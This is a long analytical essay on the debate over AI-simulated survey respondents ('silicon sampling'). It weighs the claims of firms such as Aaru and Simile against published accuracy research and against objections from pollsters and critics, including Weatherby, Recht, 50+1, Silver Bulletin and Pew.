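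Weatherby and Recht also warn, in a passage quoted by Tangermann, that simulated results can "influence public opinion itself, rather than merely to report what the public thinks". Real polls also influence opinion. Recht mentions someone in the forecasting class who believed that Zohran Mamdani could become mayor of New York only once reputable polls measured his growing support. But those polls recorded what some New Yorkers had told pollsters, and other people took his chances more seriously as a result. With a simulation, the influence begins with a company's choice of model, profiles and prompt. If the result is wrong, readers may adjust their opinions to match a majority that doesn't exist.

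This seems to be the best reason for treating simulation as worse than a bad poll. A bad poll still limits what its sponsor can report, because the sponsor has to find people who will give the desired answers or discard the answers people gave. With a simulation, the sponsor could in principle keep changing the prompt until the result was convenient, and each attempt would cost very little. There is no evidence that Aaru or Heartland Forward did this.

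### The damage to public knowledge

The essay ends by warning that "pure fictions" are about to become scientific and political knowledge. According to Tangermann, it also says that Aaru and similar companies are raising hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the field has partnerships with Stanford University and Gallup. Weatherby and Recht mention these names to show that the practice has spread well beyond a few start-ups and that established institutions might lend it their reputations.

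"Fictions" fairly describes the respondents but not necessarily the percentages. The essay likewise calls Aaru's findings "made up", but a model's estimate can be close to the truth, as Aaru's figure for knowledge of the US death rate may well have been. The Axios story falsely implied that someone had obtained that figure by asking people. The essay's case is therefore stronger as an objection to how simulated results are presented than as a claim about their accuracy, and the objection would hold even if the simulations were quite good.

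Weatherby and Recht also predict that simulations will "sow distrust". People who learn that a reported poll had no human respondents may start to doubt polls of real people. This is a reasonable forecast, but the essay's sources don't include a measurement of the effect.

Recht's dislike of polls matters most at this step. In the companion post, he writes that he and Weatherby both think the polling industry is "harmful to the public sphere". *Off to the Races* explains some of the reasons. Recht considers election polls entertainment that lets reporters cover politics like a sport. He thinks polls also make reporters appear objective, because they can report other people's opinions while pretending to have none. He calls this the "quantification trap". Recht (2026) was harsher still on 4 December in *Beyond the Forecast*, describing election forecasting as "straw-poll infotainment" that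 people had turned into pseudoscience.

The admission affects what readers should take from the essay, though it doesn't refute it. Most people who worry about the ruin of polling want better polls, but Weatherby and Recht would apparently prefer much less polling. They regard silicon sampling as the result of faults the industry already had. Someone who thinks polls give ordinary people a voice between elections has a different and arguably better reason to oppose simulation.

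### Recht's position in October

By autumn, Recht was willing to concede more to the other side. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht 2026), published on 29 October, was a post for a class on silicon sampling. In it, Recht recalls laughing at the idea on first hearing of it in 2024, and is still puzzled that anyone thinks it is a good one. But Recht also writes that language models are "excellent" at prediction, citing work by Eva Vivalt, released the day before, in which models predicted the results of preregistered randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. Recht thinks the remaining academic disagreements are about measurement.

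This concession is important but limited. A randomized trial measures the difference between two groups, while a poll usually reports a level, such as the percentage of Americans who support paid leave. A model that put every figure 10 points too high could still get every difference exactly right. Success with trials therefore doesn't show that a model can estimate levels accurately.

Recht's objection about measurement concerns construct validity, which is whether a number measures the thing it is named after. A thermometer reading counts as a measurement because it is connected to heat in ways people understand and can check. For opinions, the connection has to come from a theory of how an answer relates to other things people believe and do. For example, if a survey question measures concern about maternal mortality, people who express more concern should be more likely to donate to a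 maternal health charity or vote for a candidate who promises action. Researchers can check this by following real respondents, but not simulated ones, which have no money or vote and can only generate answers about what they would do.

Recht also points out that simulations often reproduce the average answer of a demographic group but make everyone in the group alike. Recht jokes that the models predict the same response from all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog. Recht leaves open whether the model or the researchers' questions are at fault. If two professors have identical profiles, the model has no information to distinguish them. Asking for probabilities restores a split within the group but does not show which professors disagree or why.

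A week later, Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, added that predicting something doesn't prove that one understands it. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a person who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be right on average without knowing what causes rain. Similarly, a model could match many survey percentages by repeating older ones, but it would then miss a sudden change in opinion.

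Makers of simulations have a good reply to the objection about measurement, since their product is meant to predict what a survey would find. If it does so reliably, the simulated result carries the same information as the survey result, whatever that information is worth. Recht can't easily dismiss this reply by appealing to the quality of surveys, because he concedes in the October post that nobody has satisfactorily explained what a poll of people measures, a century after the journalist Walter Lippmann raised doubts about public opinion. He also mentions a Pew study that found differences between simulated and human samples, and asks which of the two is right and whether one should trust an online panel.

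The reply works only if the simulation is reliable on the question being asked, even when the question is new or opinion on it has recently changed. Someone has to keep interviewing people to know whether the simulation is reliable in those cases.

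## The case for simulated respondents

Supporters of silicon sampling make very different claims about it. The founders of Aaru have argued that simulation will replace polls. Ben Warner of Electric Twin regards it as another tool, suited to some jobs and not others. Gallup's researchers say only that it deserves testing under clear standards, and have begun testing it. Published research offers some support for the two more modest claims, but very little of it suggests that polls are obsolete.

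### Replacement, tool or experiment

In 2024 Cameron Fink, Aaru's chief executive, said that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. Pollsters were still working before the November 2026 midterms, so Fink was wrong unless he meant the 2028 presidential election, as Silver Bulletin allowed. The founders' argument is partly about accuracy. Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, reported their view that the way to predict an election is to ignore the humans. Fink held to this view after Aaru wrongly forecast a narrow win for Kamala Harris in 2024, telling Semafor that the race had been a coin flip.

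Warner thinks it is a mistake to expect a new tool to replace the old ones. He told Silver Bulletin that pollsters have always had a hammer and a screwdriver, and now they have a saw. He conceded that asking people how they will vote is probably more accurate than predicting their votes from other data, though he thinks his system would help a campaign model turnout.

Gallup is more cautious still. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter rule out using simulated answers for the company's published population estimates or in place of interviews in its tracking surveys. They see possible uses in refining questions, testing new concepts and modeling hard-to-reach groups. They also promise never to describe simulated results in words that imply people were surveyed, a standard that Heartland Forward's "poll" would not have met.

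Most makers of simulations seem closer to Warner's position than to Fink's. For *It's kind of like magic*, Key (2026) spoke to several British founders who described their products as filling gaps in human research. One of them, James He of Artificial Societies, sells simulated audiences to businesses but doesn't think politicians should use them as a substitute for meeting voters.

### How the firms build their simulations

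Fink, Ned Koh and John Kessler founded Aaru in March 2024, when they were 18, 19 and 15. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the firm surveys thousands of agents with demographic profiles, but that Koh thinks its advantage lies in its data. He argues that rivals who train their agents on surveys import the biases of surveys, whereas Aaru trains and checks its models on records of behavior such as election results, card purchases and food-delivery orders. Koh hasn't disclosed how the system infers a person's opinions from their purchases.

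Electric Twin, which works from its customers' data, makes several predictions for each simulated respondent using different models and prompts, then averages them. If every prediction contains a shared error b and an independent error of typical size s, the average of k predictions still contains all of b, but the independent part shrinks to about s/√k. Averaging nine predictions would cut an independent error of 6 points to 2. But if all nine overestimate young men's support for a policy by 6 points, the average will also be 6 points too high. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors.

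Simile grew out of research at Stanford University. Joon Sung Park, one of the people behind it, became known for "Smallville", a 2023 study that put 25 AI agents in a virtual town. Simile builds its agents from real individuals, which makes them digital twins in the strict sense. Gallup's version uses long interviews and ordinary survey answers, and prompts each agent to draw on the relevant parts when predicting a new answer. Simile says it is developing a model that predicts human behavior "in any situation, at any scale", which goes far beyond what its founders' research has tested.

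The buyers are mostly businesses. Roytburg lists the consultancies EY and Accenture, McDonald's and the drug company Bayer among Aaru's clients and investors, and reports that the sparkling-water company Spindrift launched a still tea after working with Aaru. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* names CVS, Deloitte, Wealthfront and Gallup as Simile's customers. Some established pollsters have bought or built similar products. YouGov acquired Yabble, a New Zealand firm that makes synthetic responses, in 2024. There is also political demand. Aaru's *Working toward a more certain future* says the company's work helps "select candidates for office", and Key describes a firm preparing simulated voters for canvassers in a British mayoral election.

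Investors have put a lot of money into these companies. Aaru had raised about $88 million by June 2026. A round in December 2025 valued it at $1 billion, more than 100 times its annual recurring revenue, though some investors bought in at a lower price. Simile raised $100 million and then another $200 million within a few months in 2026. Electric Twin raised much less, $14 million according to Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round* (2026). Its founders came from the British government, where Warner was chief data adviser to the prime minister and Alex Cooper directed Covid-19 testing from Downing Street, according to Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round*. These sums are evidence of demand, and customers may have good reasons for buying, but investors can be wrong about whether a product works.

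### Cost and reluctant respondents

The best-supported argument for simulation is that it is fast and cheap. Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000 in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*. Lam and colleagues paid half a cent per questionnaire when they sent all the questions at once, and at that rate 1,000 simulated respondents would cost $5.

That price leaves out the cost of learning about the people being simulated. In the Stanford interview study that led to Simile, the researchers paid 1,052 people $60 each, or about $63,000. A customer who would otherwise buy $20,000 surveys would need to replace four of them to recover those payments alone. The saving grows if the same agents can answer hundreds of questions on many topics, but disappears if people's opinions change and someone has to interview them again.

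Simulated respondents are cheap, which makes them especially useful before a real survey begins. A researcher can try a question on them, notice a confusing answer option, and fix it the same afternoon. If the simulation misleads the researcher, the survey may be a little worse, but real people still provide the results. A company can also test an idea privately. Key reports that businesses already do this with plans they don't want leaked, and suggests that ministers might do the same with budget proposals, which now tend to appear in newspapers first.

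Supporters also argue that simulations can represent people who ignore pollsters. Berger, Schneier and colleagues write in *Using AI for Political Polling* that AI agents "always pick up the phone". A campaign could question simulated married men of retirement age in rural Illinois who have no degree and lost a job in the last recession. An ordinary poll might reach two or three such men. The campaign could then ask the simulated men why they answered as they did, and keep asking without tiring respondents or tempting them to please an interviewer.

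But the firm still has to find out what these men think, and neither past surveys nor a language model's training text covers everyone equally well. Key cites research led by Shibani Santurkar that found Mormons and widows were among the groups that every model in the study represented poorly. Aaru's approach has an advantage here because people who hang up on pollsters still shop and vote. But to infer someone's view of abortion from their shopping, a firm needs to know both the shopping habits and the abortion views of at least some people, and it normally learns those views by asking.

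### When people are wrong about themselves

Koh's favorite argument is that people mislead researchers about their own behavior. He cites a global wealth study for which EY spent six months surveying 3,600 people in 30 countries. In the survey, 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. According to Koh, only 20% to 30% of heirs do. Aaru reran the survey without access to the answers, and roughly 40% of its simulated respondents said they would stay.

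The simulation would have been a better guide than the survey for a bank that wants to know how many clients it will keep. It was 10 to 20 points too high, while the survey was more than 50 points too high. But as a copy of the survey, the simulation was 42 points off. Koh can count this as a success only because he has a figure for what heirs actually do. A customer without one can't tell whether a simulation that differs from a survey is more accurate or just wrong.

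Opinion polls mostly ask questions with no independent figure to check the answers against, so nobody can show that a simulation got closer to the truth than people's own answers. The gap between intentions and behavior is a good reason to be careful with surveys about future purchases or drinking habits, but not to replace people when the question is what they think.

A report by Aaru and EY gives two cases in which a simulation came closer than a survey to a real-world figure. Silver Bulletin advised readers to be skeptical, because the report reads like an advertisement and nobody made the predictions in advance. The lack of advance predictions weakens the retention example as a test, because if the true rate was already public, the language model's training data may have included it.

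### Agents built from interviews

The academic case for simulation began with Argyle and colleagues' 2023 paper. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, the demographic backgrounds of real types of people and compared its output with human answers. In one task, which Key describes, they asked for four words about Democrats or Republicans. The model usually produced four words but sometimes produced a short essay or nothing at all, much as people do. Argyle and colleagues concluded that the model had "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the ideas and attitudes in its answers went together in the same patterns as those of people with the same background.

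Berger and colleagues later ran a similar test with GPT-3.5. It matched people fairly well on abortion and approval of the Supreme Court, but reversed the partisan split on American intervention in Ukraine, with liberal agents opposed and conservative agents in favor. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion. Berger and colleagues think agents can avoid such mistakes by reading current news before they answer. That may well help, but the firm must guess how the news will affect people who have just changed their minds.

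Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried a different remedy in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They gave the model much more information about each person. They recruited 1,052 Americans who resembled the population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer followed a script written by sociologists and talked to each participant for two hours about topics ranging from their life story to their views on policing. The researchers then put each participant's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

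The participants and their agents answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans. The agents chose the same option as their human counterparts 68.85% of the time. Two weeks later the participants answered the questions again, and they matched their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time. The headline figure is the ratio of the two:

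68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Dividing by the participants' own consistency makes sense, because a model can't fairly be expected to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But it also makes the score higher than the raw accuracy, so the agents that scored 85% were wrong on nearly a third of the questions. Picking options at random would be right about 27% of the time and score 33%. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and ideology scored 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

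Predicting individuals' answers is also a different task from estimating a topline. If 70% of people favor a policy and a model predicts that everyone does, it will be correct for 70% of individuals, slightly better than Park's agents, but its estimate of overall support will be 100%. Another model could estimate the 70% exactly while predicting the wrong answer for many individuals.

A later revision of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, addresses this. It uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives some agents the person's answers to other survey questions as well as the interview. These agents matched their human counterparts 73% of the time, and their answers varied 87% as much as people's did, compared with 70% for agents that had only demographic profiles. Their average error in a question's mean fell by half,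 to 0.16 standard deviations, which would be 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. This is progress, and it favors Simile's approach over simple profiles, but the error is still large for anyone who wants to publish a national percentage.

The study also tested behavior directly, in five economic games played for real money. In the revised version, none of the agents, including those built from interviews, predicted people's choices more closely than guessing the average choice for everyone. This shows that a detailed account of someone's life and opinions may not be enough to predict what that person will do with money. It doesn't refute Koh, because the games are very different from grocery shopping and these agents had no purchase records.

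### Predicting the results of experiments

Some of the most impressive research is on predicting the results of survey experiments, in which researchers typically show some people a message, show others nothing or something neutral, and compare the two groups' answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 of these experiments on nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4 simulate both groups and used the difference between the average answers as the prediction. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.85, so they accounted for about 72% of the variation (0.85 squared). Human forecasters did no better. *Position* (2025), an academic paper in favor of simulation, called this the largest test so far.

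*Nature* published the final version in July 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as the first author. It covers 469 effects among 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was probably not just repeating results from its training data. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower but still about as high as expert forecasters achieved. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the findings but warned against treating simulated respondents as a direct substitute for people.

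The main weakness was that GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this error, so if three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is still perfect. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that human forecasters also overestimate effects on average. The error matters when researchers use predictions to plan a study. In Park and colleagues' revised paper, the best-informed agents exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9. The sample a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who relied on a prediction exaggerated that much would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

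Newer models predict effect sizes much better, at least when asked for them directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered before their trials and asked them to forecast the results without internet access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all first released in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended, so that it could not have already seen the results. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers.

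GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other papers. For a yes-or-no outcome that divides people evenly, these are errors of about 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The width of the models' forecast ranges was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy, since forecasts with wider ranges missed by more. This lends some support to a proposal by Berger and colleagues to have simulations flag the questions on which they are likely to fail, so that those questions can be put to real people.

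Vivalt's study is strong evidence that language models can forecast social science results, but only indirect evidence for simulated respondents, because it didn't use any. The model read a description of the trial and predicted the effect, as an economist might. A firm could use the same method without simulating thousands of respondents.

More importantly, the models forecast effects, while polls usually report levels. Suppose a health message raises support for a policy from 40% to 45%, and researchers use two models to predict the result.

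| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Model A | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Model B | 42% | 43% | 1 point |

If a model's error is e₁ for the group without the message and e₂ for the group with it, its error in the effect is e₂ − e₁. Model A makes the same 15-point error for both groups, so the errors cancel and it predicts the effect exactly, though it would be useless as a poll. Model B is within 2 points for both groups, which would satisfy many pollsters, but it misses most of the effect. Effects also tend to be small, so even a forecast of zero is often close, whereas a pollster has no equally safe guess for the share of Americans who support paid leave.

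*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) found something like Model B in practice. The researchers simulated the participants in two trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. As released, the models were wrong about vaccination rates by up to 75 points. The researchers then trained four of the models on a pilot sample of a fifth of each trial and tested them on participants left out of the training. After training, more than 80% of the simulated vaccination rates fell within the range that sampling error would explain.

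Predictions of the effects didn't improve in the same way. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the unseen participants. Models trained only on the pilot predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's 1.6. They had apparently copied the pilot, including its sampling error, without learning how people respond to money. The trials were too small to settle this, since a forecast of no effect did about as well. The models were also much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the study doesn't contradict Vivalt's.

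Batistoni and colleagues also tested combining a small human sample with a large simulated one, using the human answers to correct the simulation's errors, much as in the survey calibration that Recht describes. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, described this use to Key as "kind of like magic". In the Swedish trial, it improved precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to a sample of 1,657 or shrinking the margin of error by about 7%. But a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain, so the benefit came mostly from having asked people good questions.

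This body of research is encouraging for someone choosing between two advertisements or two campaign messages, because a rough ranking may be enough for that choice. The research offers much less support for estimates of how many people hold a view, such as "88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem".

### What the firms have shown

Warner argues that academics' poor results don't prove that nobody can get a simulation to work, especially with a complex system that has taken much more time and money to build. He is right about the logic. Park and colleagues' agents improved when they had more information, so a firm with good data on its customers might well do better than a professor with a list of demographic profiles. Silver Bulletin was somewhat sympathetic too, arguing that academics aren't especially good at forecasting elections either.

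The reply gives reasons why Electric Twin might succeed, but no evidence that it has. Morris and colleagues reported that newer models and ensembles, which combine several models as Electric Twin does, didn't fix their simulations. Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which his system reproduced survey results more accurately than the method in a recent academic paper. That is encouraging, but a firm can choose which comparisons to share.

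Independent researchers could resolve this if they had access to the products. Naxion, a research consultancy, complains in *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* (2026) that vendors mostly don't provide it, so evaluators usually test simulations they have made themselves. Warner can therefore correctly say that most academic studies haven't tested a system like his. The firms, which sell the product whose accuracy is in doubt, are largely responsible for that.

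Koh responds by telling potential customers, "Do not trust our model." He invites them to hand over an old survey, which Aaru reruns without seeing the results. This is a sensible test for the customer, particularly if the survey was never public, since the language model then can't have been trained on the answers. Outsiders hear only about the reruns that Aaru or its clients choose to discuss, and one success is weak evidence unless they know how many reruns failed.

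Of the three firms, Simile has the best published research behind it. Park and colleagues described their design, registered their main analyses in advance and reported unfavourable results, such as those from the economic games. But they tested an academic system, and their results don't establish that Simile's commercial product can model a lawsuit or predict the reaction to an earnings call. Aaru's and Electric Twin's claims to beat surveys or academic methods rest mainly on examples the firms have supplied. Joseph Wright, who co-founded the simulation start-up Semilattice, told Key that people will come to trust simulations as they trust weather forecasts, by repeatedly seeing them proved right. However, anyone can see the next day whether it rained, while checking a simulation of most opinions would require a survey.

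From the autumn of 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability panel gave long interviews, which Gallup and Simile used to build agents. Gallup is comparing the agents' answers with those of real panel members, both for individuals and for the whole population. According to Marlar and Ritter, the early results for the general population were close enough to justify more work, particularly on questions related to the original interviews. They don't give the size of the errors, but say Gallup will publish its findings.

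Gallup next plans to test three of the method's likely weak points: how accuracy declines as questions move away from the interview topics, how well the agents reproduce differences between demographic groups, and how quickly their predictions deteriorate as the world changes. Marlar and Ritter describe the validation as independent, although Index Ventures lists Gallup among Simile's customers. That commercial relationship is a good reason for Gallup to publish the questions the agents got wrong along with the ones they got right, though it doesn't invalidate the tests.

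## Pollsters who reject simulation but defend polling

Many people who conduct or collect polls agree with Weatherby and Recht that simulated respondents can't replace interviews, but they think interviews are worth defending. They held this view before the New York Times essay made the subject famous. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), a blog post about a test by Morris and Verasight with results unfavorable to simulation, appeared almost seven months before the essay.

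### 50+1's refusal

The week after the Axios story, and more than a week before the essay, 50+1 announced that its polling averages would not include any "poll" with simulated respondents. Morris, who wrote the announcement, had published a book about polls and democracy in 2022 and several reports on simulation since then.

His main argument is about the purpose of polls, which he describes as "a way of talking to people". He defines a poll as a measurement of opinion made by interviewing people chosen to represent a population. He cites the political scientist Sidney Verba, who used to say that polls do what democracy ideally should, by giving everyone an equal chance to take part. People with money and spare time find it easier to donate, lobby and attend meetings, but a random sample is as likely to include a night-shift cleaner as a retired lawyer.

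Low response rates weaken this argument. The cleaner and the lawyer may be equally likely to receive a pollster's letter, but if the lawyer is twice as likely to reply, they don't have an equal chance of being included in the results. Weighting can give cleaners as a group their proper share of the total, but only by counting the answers of the few who replied more heavily. In a simulation, however, no cleaner can give an answer the model didn't predict.

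Morris considers simulations useful for many purposes and thinks AI may emulate human behavior very accurately, perhaps soon. One of his objections would still apply then because, like Weatherby and Recht's, it concerns the purpose of polls rather than their accuracy. He also objects that simulations draw on much of the same information, so they probably share errors that averaging can't remove.

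50+1's policy excludes pure simulations, samples that mix human and simulated respondents, and predictions from purely statistical models. It is simple to apply because 50+1 doesn't have to judge the accuracy of each firm's system, but it relies on firms to be honest about their methods and wouldn't catch one that lied about interviewing people. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a sham firm called Median Strategies admitted inventing its polls of Wisconsin and Los Angeles, which it called a "short-term social experiment". Some pollsters blamed news outlets and poll trackers for failing to vet the firm's figures.

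### The Public Sentiment Institute's mixed sample

The announcement also showed the methodology of a new poll from the Public Sentiment Institute, the firm that added 114 simulated respondents to 373 real ones. Silver Bulletin already excluded all the institute's polls because it considers the firm amateur, so this one would not have affected its averages. But much larger companies are developing similar products. According to 50+1, the survey company Qualtrics announced in March that its clients could combine human and synthetic panels on one platform.

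An aggregator can't easily repair a mixed result. Suppose that 50% of the institute's 487 combined respondents favor a policy, leaving weighting aside. If the firm also discloses that 60% of the agents were in favor, the share of real people in favor is

(487 × 50% − 114 × 60%) / 373 ≈ 47%

If the firm doesn't disclose the agents' answers, the share of people who said yes could be anywhere from 35%, if every agent said yes, to 65%, if none did. An average that weights polls by sample size would also give this poll 31% more weight than it would get from its human interviews alone.

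50+1's ban on mixed samples appears to exclude some legitimate estimates. The method that Horta Ribeiro called "kind of like magic" uses human answers to correct a model's errors, and doesn't treat simulated respondents as extra interviews. A pollster who applied it properly could publish a legitimate estimate with a valid margin of error. The loss is probably small for now, and a rule with exceptions would force the site to inspect every firm's statistics.

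### Silver Bulletin on the value of new data

Silver Bulletin published *AI polls are fake polls* around 11 April, five days after the essay. The article responds to the Axios story and doesn't mention the essay. Its author, who collects polls for the site, argues that a poll's main purpose is to gather new data, even if forecasters later use it to make predictions, while a simulation gathers no new data and only predicts what a poll would show.

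The article acknowledges that pollsters' modeling choices can change their results dramatically, but argues that adjusting answers people gave is meaningfully different from predicting answers nobody gave. The site applies the same principle to estimates from multilevel regression and poststratification, which it leaves out of its averages. It considers it extremely misleading to describe these estimates as if the pollster had collected new data in many states or districts. The objection is more credible because the site did not invent a special rule for AI.

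Nate Silver, who edited the article, added that he thinks original data becomes more valuable as AI makes it cheaper to draw conclusions from data. His example is a young Black man who voted for Trump, the kind of voter pollsters struggle to reach. A model can estimate what such men think from past votes and other surveys, much as Silver's forecasts smooth out noisy state polls, but it won't detect a shift in their opinions.

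Suppose 80% of these men approved of Trump last year and 60% do now. A model with only last year's data will still estimate about 80%, whether it simulates 100 of them or 100,000. A pollster who interviews a random 100 will have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is wide but still small enough to show that approval has fallen. Rival campaigns can use the same language model but don't have the interviews. Silver would therefore spend more on finding a representative sample, then hire analysts, perhaps assisted by AI, to work out what the answers mean for strategy.

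This is good advice for a campaign in which opinion is moving. It is less persuasive on questions where opinion has barely changed in years, because the old data already contains most of what a new poll would find. It also assumes that the campaign can afford to reach these men, and the expense of reaching them is one reason people turned to simulation.

The pollsters the article quotes care more about representation. Natalie Jackson, a vice president at GQR Insights, wants to keep simulation out of politics because pollsters are trying to "represent the voice of the people". John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, doesn't think simulation counts as research, since the user is asking a machine "to tell you what you already believe".

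Both also doubt that simulations are reliable for much beyond common toplines. Jackson mentions Arizona and Nevada voters who backed both Trump and expanded abortion access in 2024, a combination that a model relying on party stereotypes would tend to miss. Hagner had heard at industry meetings that researchers couldn't get simulated respondents to be as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. His account is secondhand but plausible, because AI companies train their models to avoid offensive statements. It also fits the research by Santurkar that Key describes, in which training on human feedback moved a model's answers closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

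### Courtney Kennedy's Q&A for Pew

Pew Research Center published its Q&A with Kennedy on 12 May. Its opening links to the essay and to Futurism's article about it, so Pew was responding at least partly to Weatherby and Recht. Kennedy says that Pew interviews only real people and has tested silicon sampling purely to learn about it. She argues that leaders learn from polls what hardships the public faces and what it wants the government to do. She warns that the country may misunderstand what is happening to its own people if pollsters stop asking them and assume that AI can supply the answers.

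Kennedy says AI estimates commonly stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. Four months later, Pew published an experiment in which digital twins also estimated opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Like Morris, Kennedy accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers but maintains that polling would still require asking people.

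Much of the Q&A concerns fraud. Kennedy imagines someone who opens five AI-run accounts on opt-in panels. If each account completes 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, the owner makes $1,000 a day, or $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each, so answering them with AI would earn about $22 a month. The low return makes organized fraud unlikely on Pew's panel, though a member could still use AI to save effort.

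Fraud complicates the case against simulation for pollsters who use opt-in panels, because they can't promise that real people answered their questions unless they keep bots out. Silver Bulletin reports conflicting evidence on how well the usual checks work, and warns that undetectable AI agents might end online polling. Kennedy acknowledges that recruiting people by post doesn't guarantee accuracy either. She notes that some probability polls in recent elections were far off because their pollsters had weighted them badly.

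### Reactions in the press and among campaigns

Futurism sided with the essay but presented it as a defense of polls. Tangermann said silicon sampling could undermine the value of opinion polling, and treated statistical adjustment as a long-standing way to cope with few responses, whereas Weatherby and Recht regard that adjustment as part of how the trouble began. Futurism's headline blamed "foolish pollsters", although its main example was a simulation company working for an advocacy group.

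The market for human research gave some companies a reason to join the dispute. On 15 April 2026, the research vendor Echo Group published *Public Opinion Requires the Public*, a direct reply to the essay. It reduces the essay to "a simple point", that a result is not the public's view if no people were involved. It grants that polls are expensive and miss many people, but argues that simulation changes what is being measured.

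The New Statesman's article of 5 May focused more on the Axios story and quoted the essay only once, for its remark that silicon sampling is "suddenly everywhere". Key found British researchers divided. Fintan Smith, who used to work for YouGov, thought simulation might handle a routine market-research tracker but fail on anything new. His example was party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes, for which a model would have no precedent. Jon Nash, whose firm makes simulated voters, said people working on policy have little interest in synthetic data because it lacks credibility. Key thought simulation was unlikely to match human surveys but saw a stronger case for combining the two, which 50+1 had ruled out.

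Aaron Brown, a hedge fund risk manager, dissented in *For Investors Trying to Price Risk, AI Polling Is Long Overdue*, a column published by RealClearMarkets on 14 April 2026. He seems to be answering Silver Bulletin, since he repeats its example of a white, college-educated person in Utah who earns $70,000. He agrees that simulations aren't polls, but calls ordinary polling "a model masquerading as measurement". He thinks simulation will be most useful in countries such as Iran and Russia, where people may be afraid to answer honestly and an imperfect estimate is better than none.

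An estimate for Iran could be useful, but investors would have no trustworthy survey or election to check it against. Brown also writes that advocacy organizations with a stake in the answer don't fund AI polls. But Heartland Forward had commissioned Aaru's maternal health simulation and released the results less than four weeks earlier.

Campaigns' reactions split partly along party lines. Hagner told Silver Bulletin that any campaign using simulation was keeping it "incredibly quiet", and the site warned that a Democratic pollster might not know what Republicans were doing. Three days later, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican operatives were using Aaru to question simulated voters and test advertisements. The operatives praised its speed, its price and how well it reproduced the make-up of a local electorate. They gave no figures for the accuracy of the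 simulated voters' answers, which are harder to get right than their profiles.

Some Republicans also used MiroFish, a platform that simulates how people will react to events such as the end of the Iran war. They loaded polls and news stories into it, so this kind of simulation still needs pollsters. Many Democratic operatives were more wary of AI in general because they worried about privacy and their jobs. These concerns have little to do with whether simulated answers are accurate.

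People in the campaign trade were still raising the objection on election day. Allen Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a column for Campaigns & Elections, cites Kennedy's Q&A and argues that plausible answers are more dangerous than ridiculous ones. A model can give a convincing account of what a 52-year-old suburban Republican woman thinks, but two such women may interpret the same campaign message completely differently. Porter is less worried about consumer research, because people may feel much the same about a household product as they did six months ago.

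### What the critics sell

Several of these critics would lose business if customers accepted simulations as polls. The table lists the main reactions with their dates, immediate causes, and any obvious commercial or institutional interests.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Responding to | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50+1 | Late March | The Axios story | Sells subscriptions to its polling data |
| Silver Bulletin | About 11 April | The Axios story and Aaru's marketing | Publishes polling averages and forecasts |
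| RealClearMarkets | 14 April | Critics of AI polls | None stated |
| Echo Group | 15 April | The essay | Sells research |
| Tangermann | April | The essay | None stated |
| Key | 5 May | Mainly the Axios story | None stated |
| Pew Research Center | 12 May | The essay and Futurism's article | Runs a panel of human respondents |

Morris has tested simulations with Verasight, and he discloses that the firm also conducts the polls for his newsletter, *Strength In Numbers*. Verasight sells human surveys, so it has a clear interest in the results of such tests. One of them, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, reports a typical error of 8.3 points for simulations and 6.4 for polling averages.

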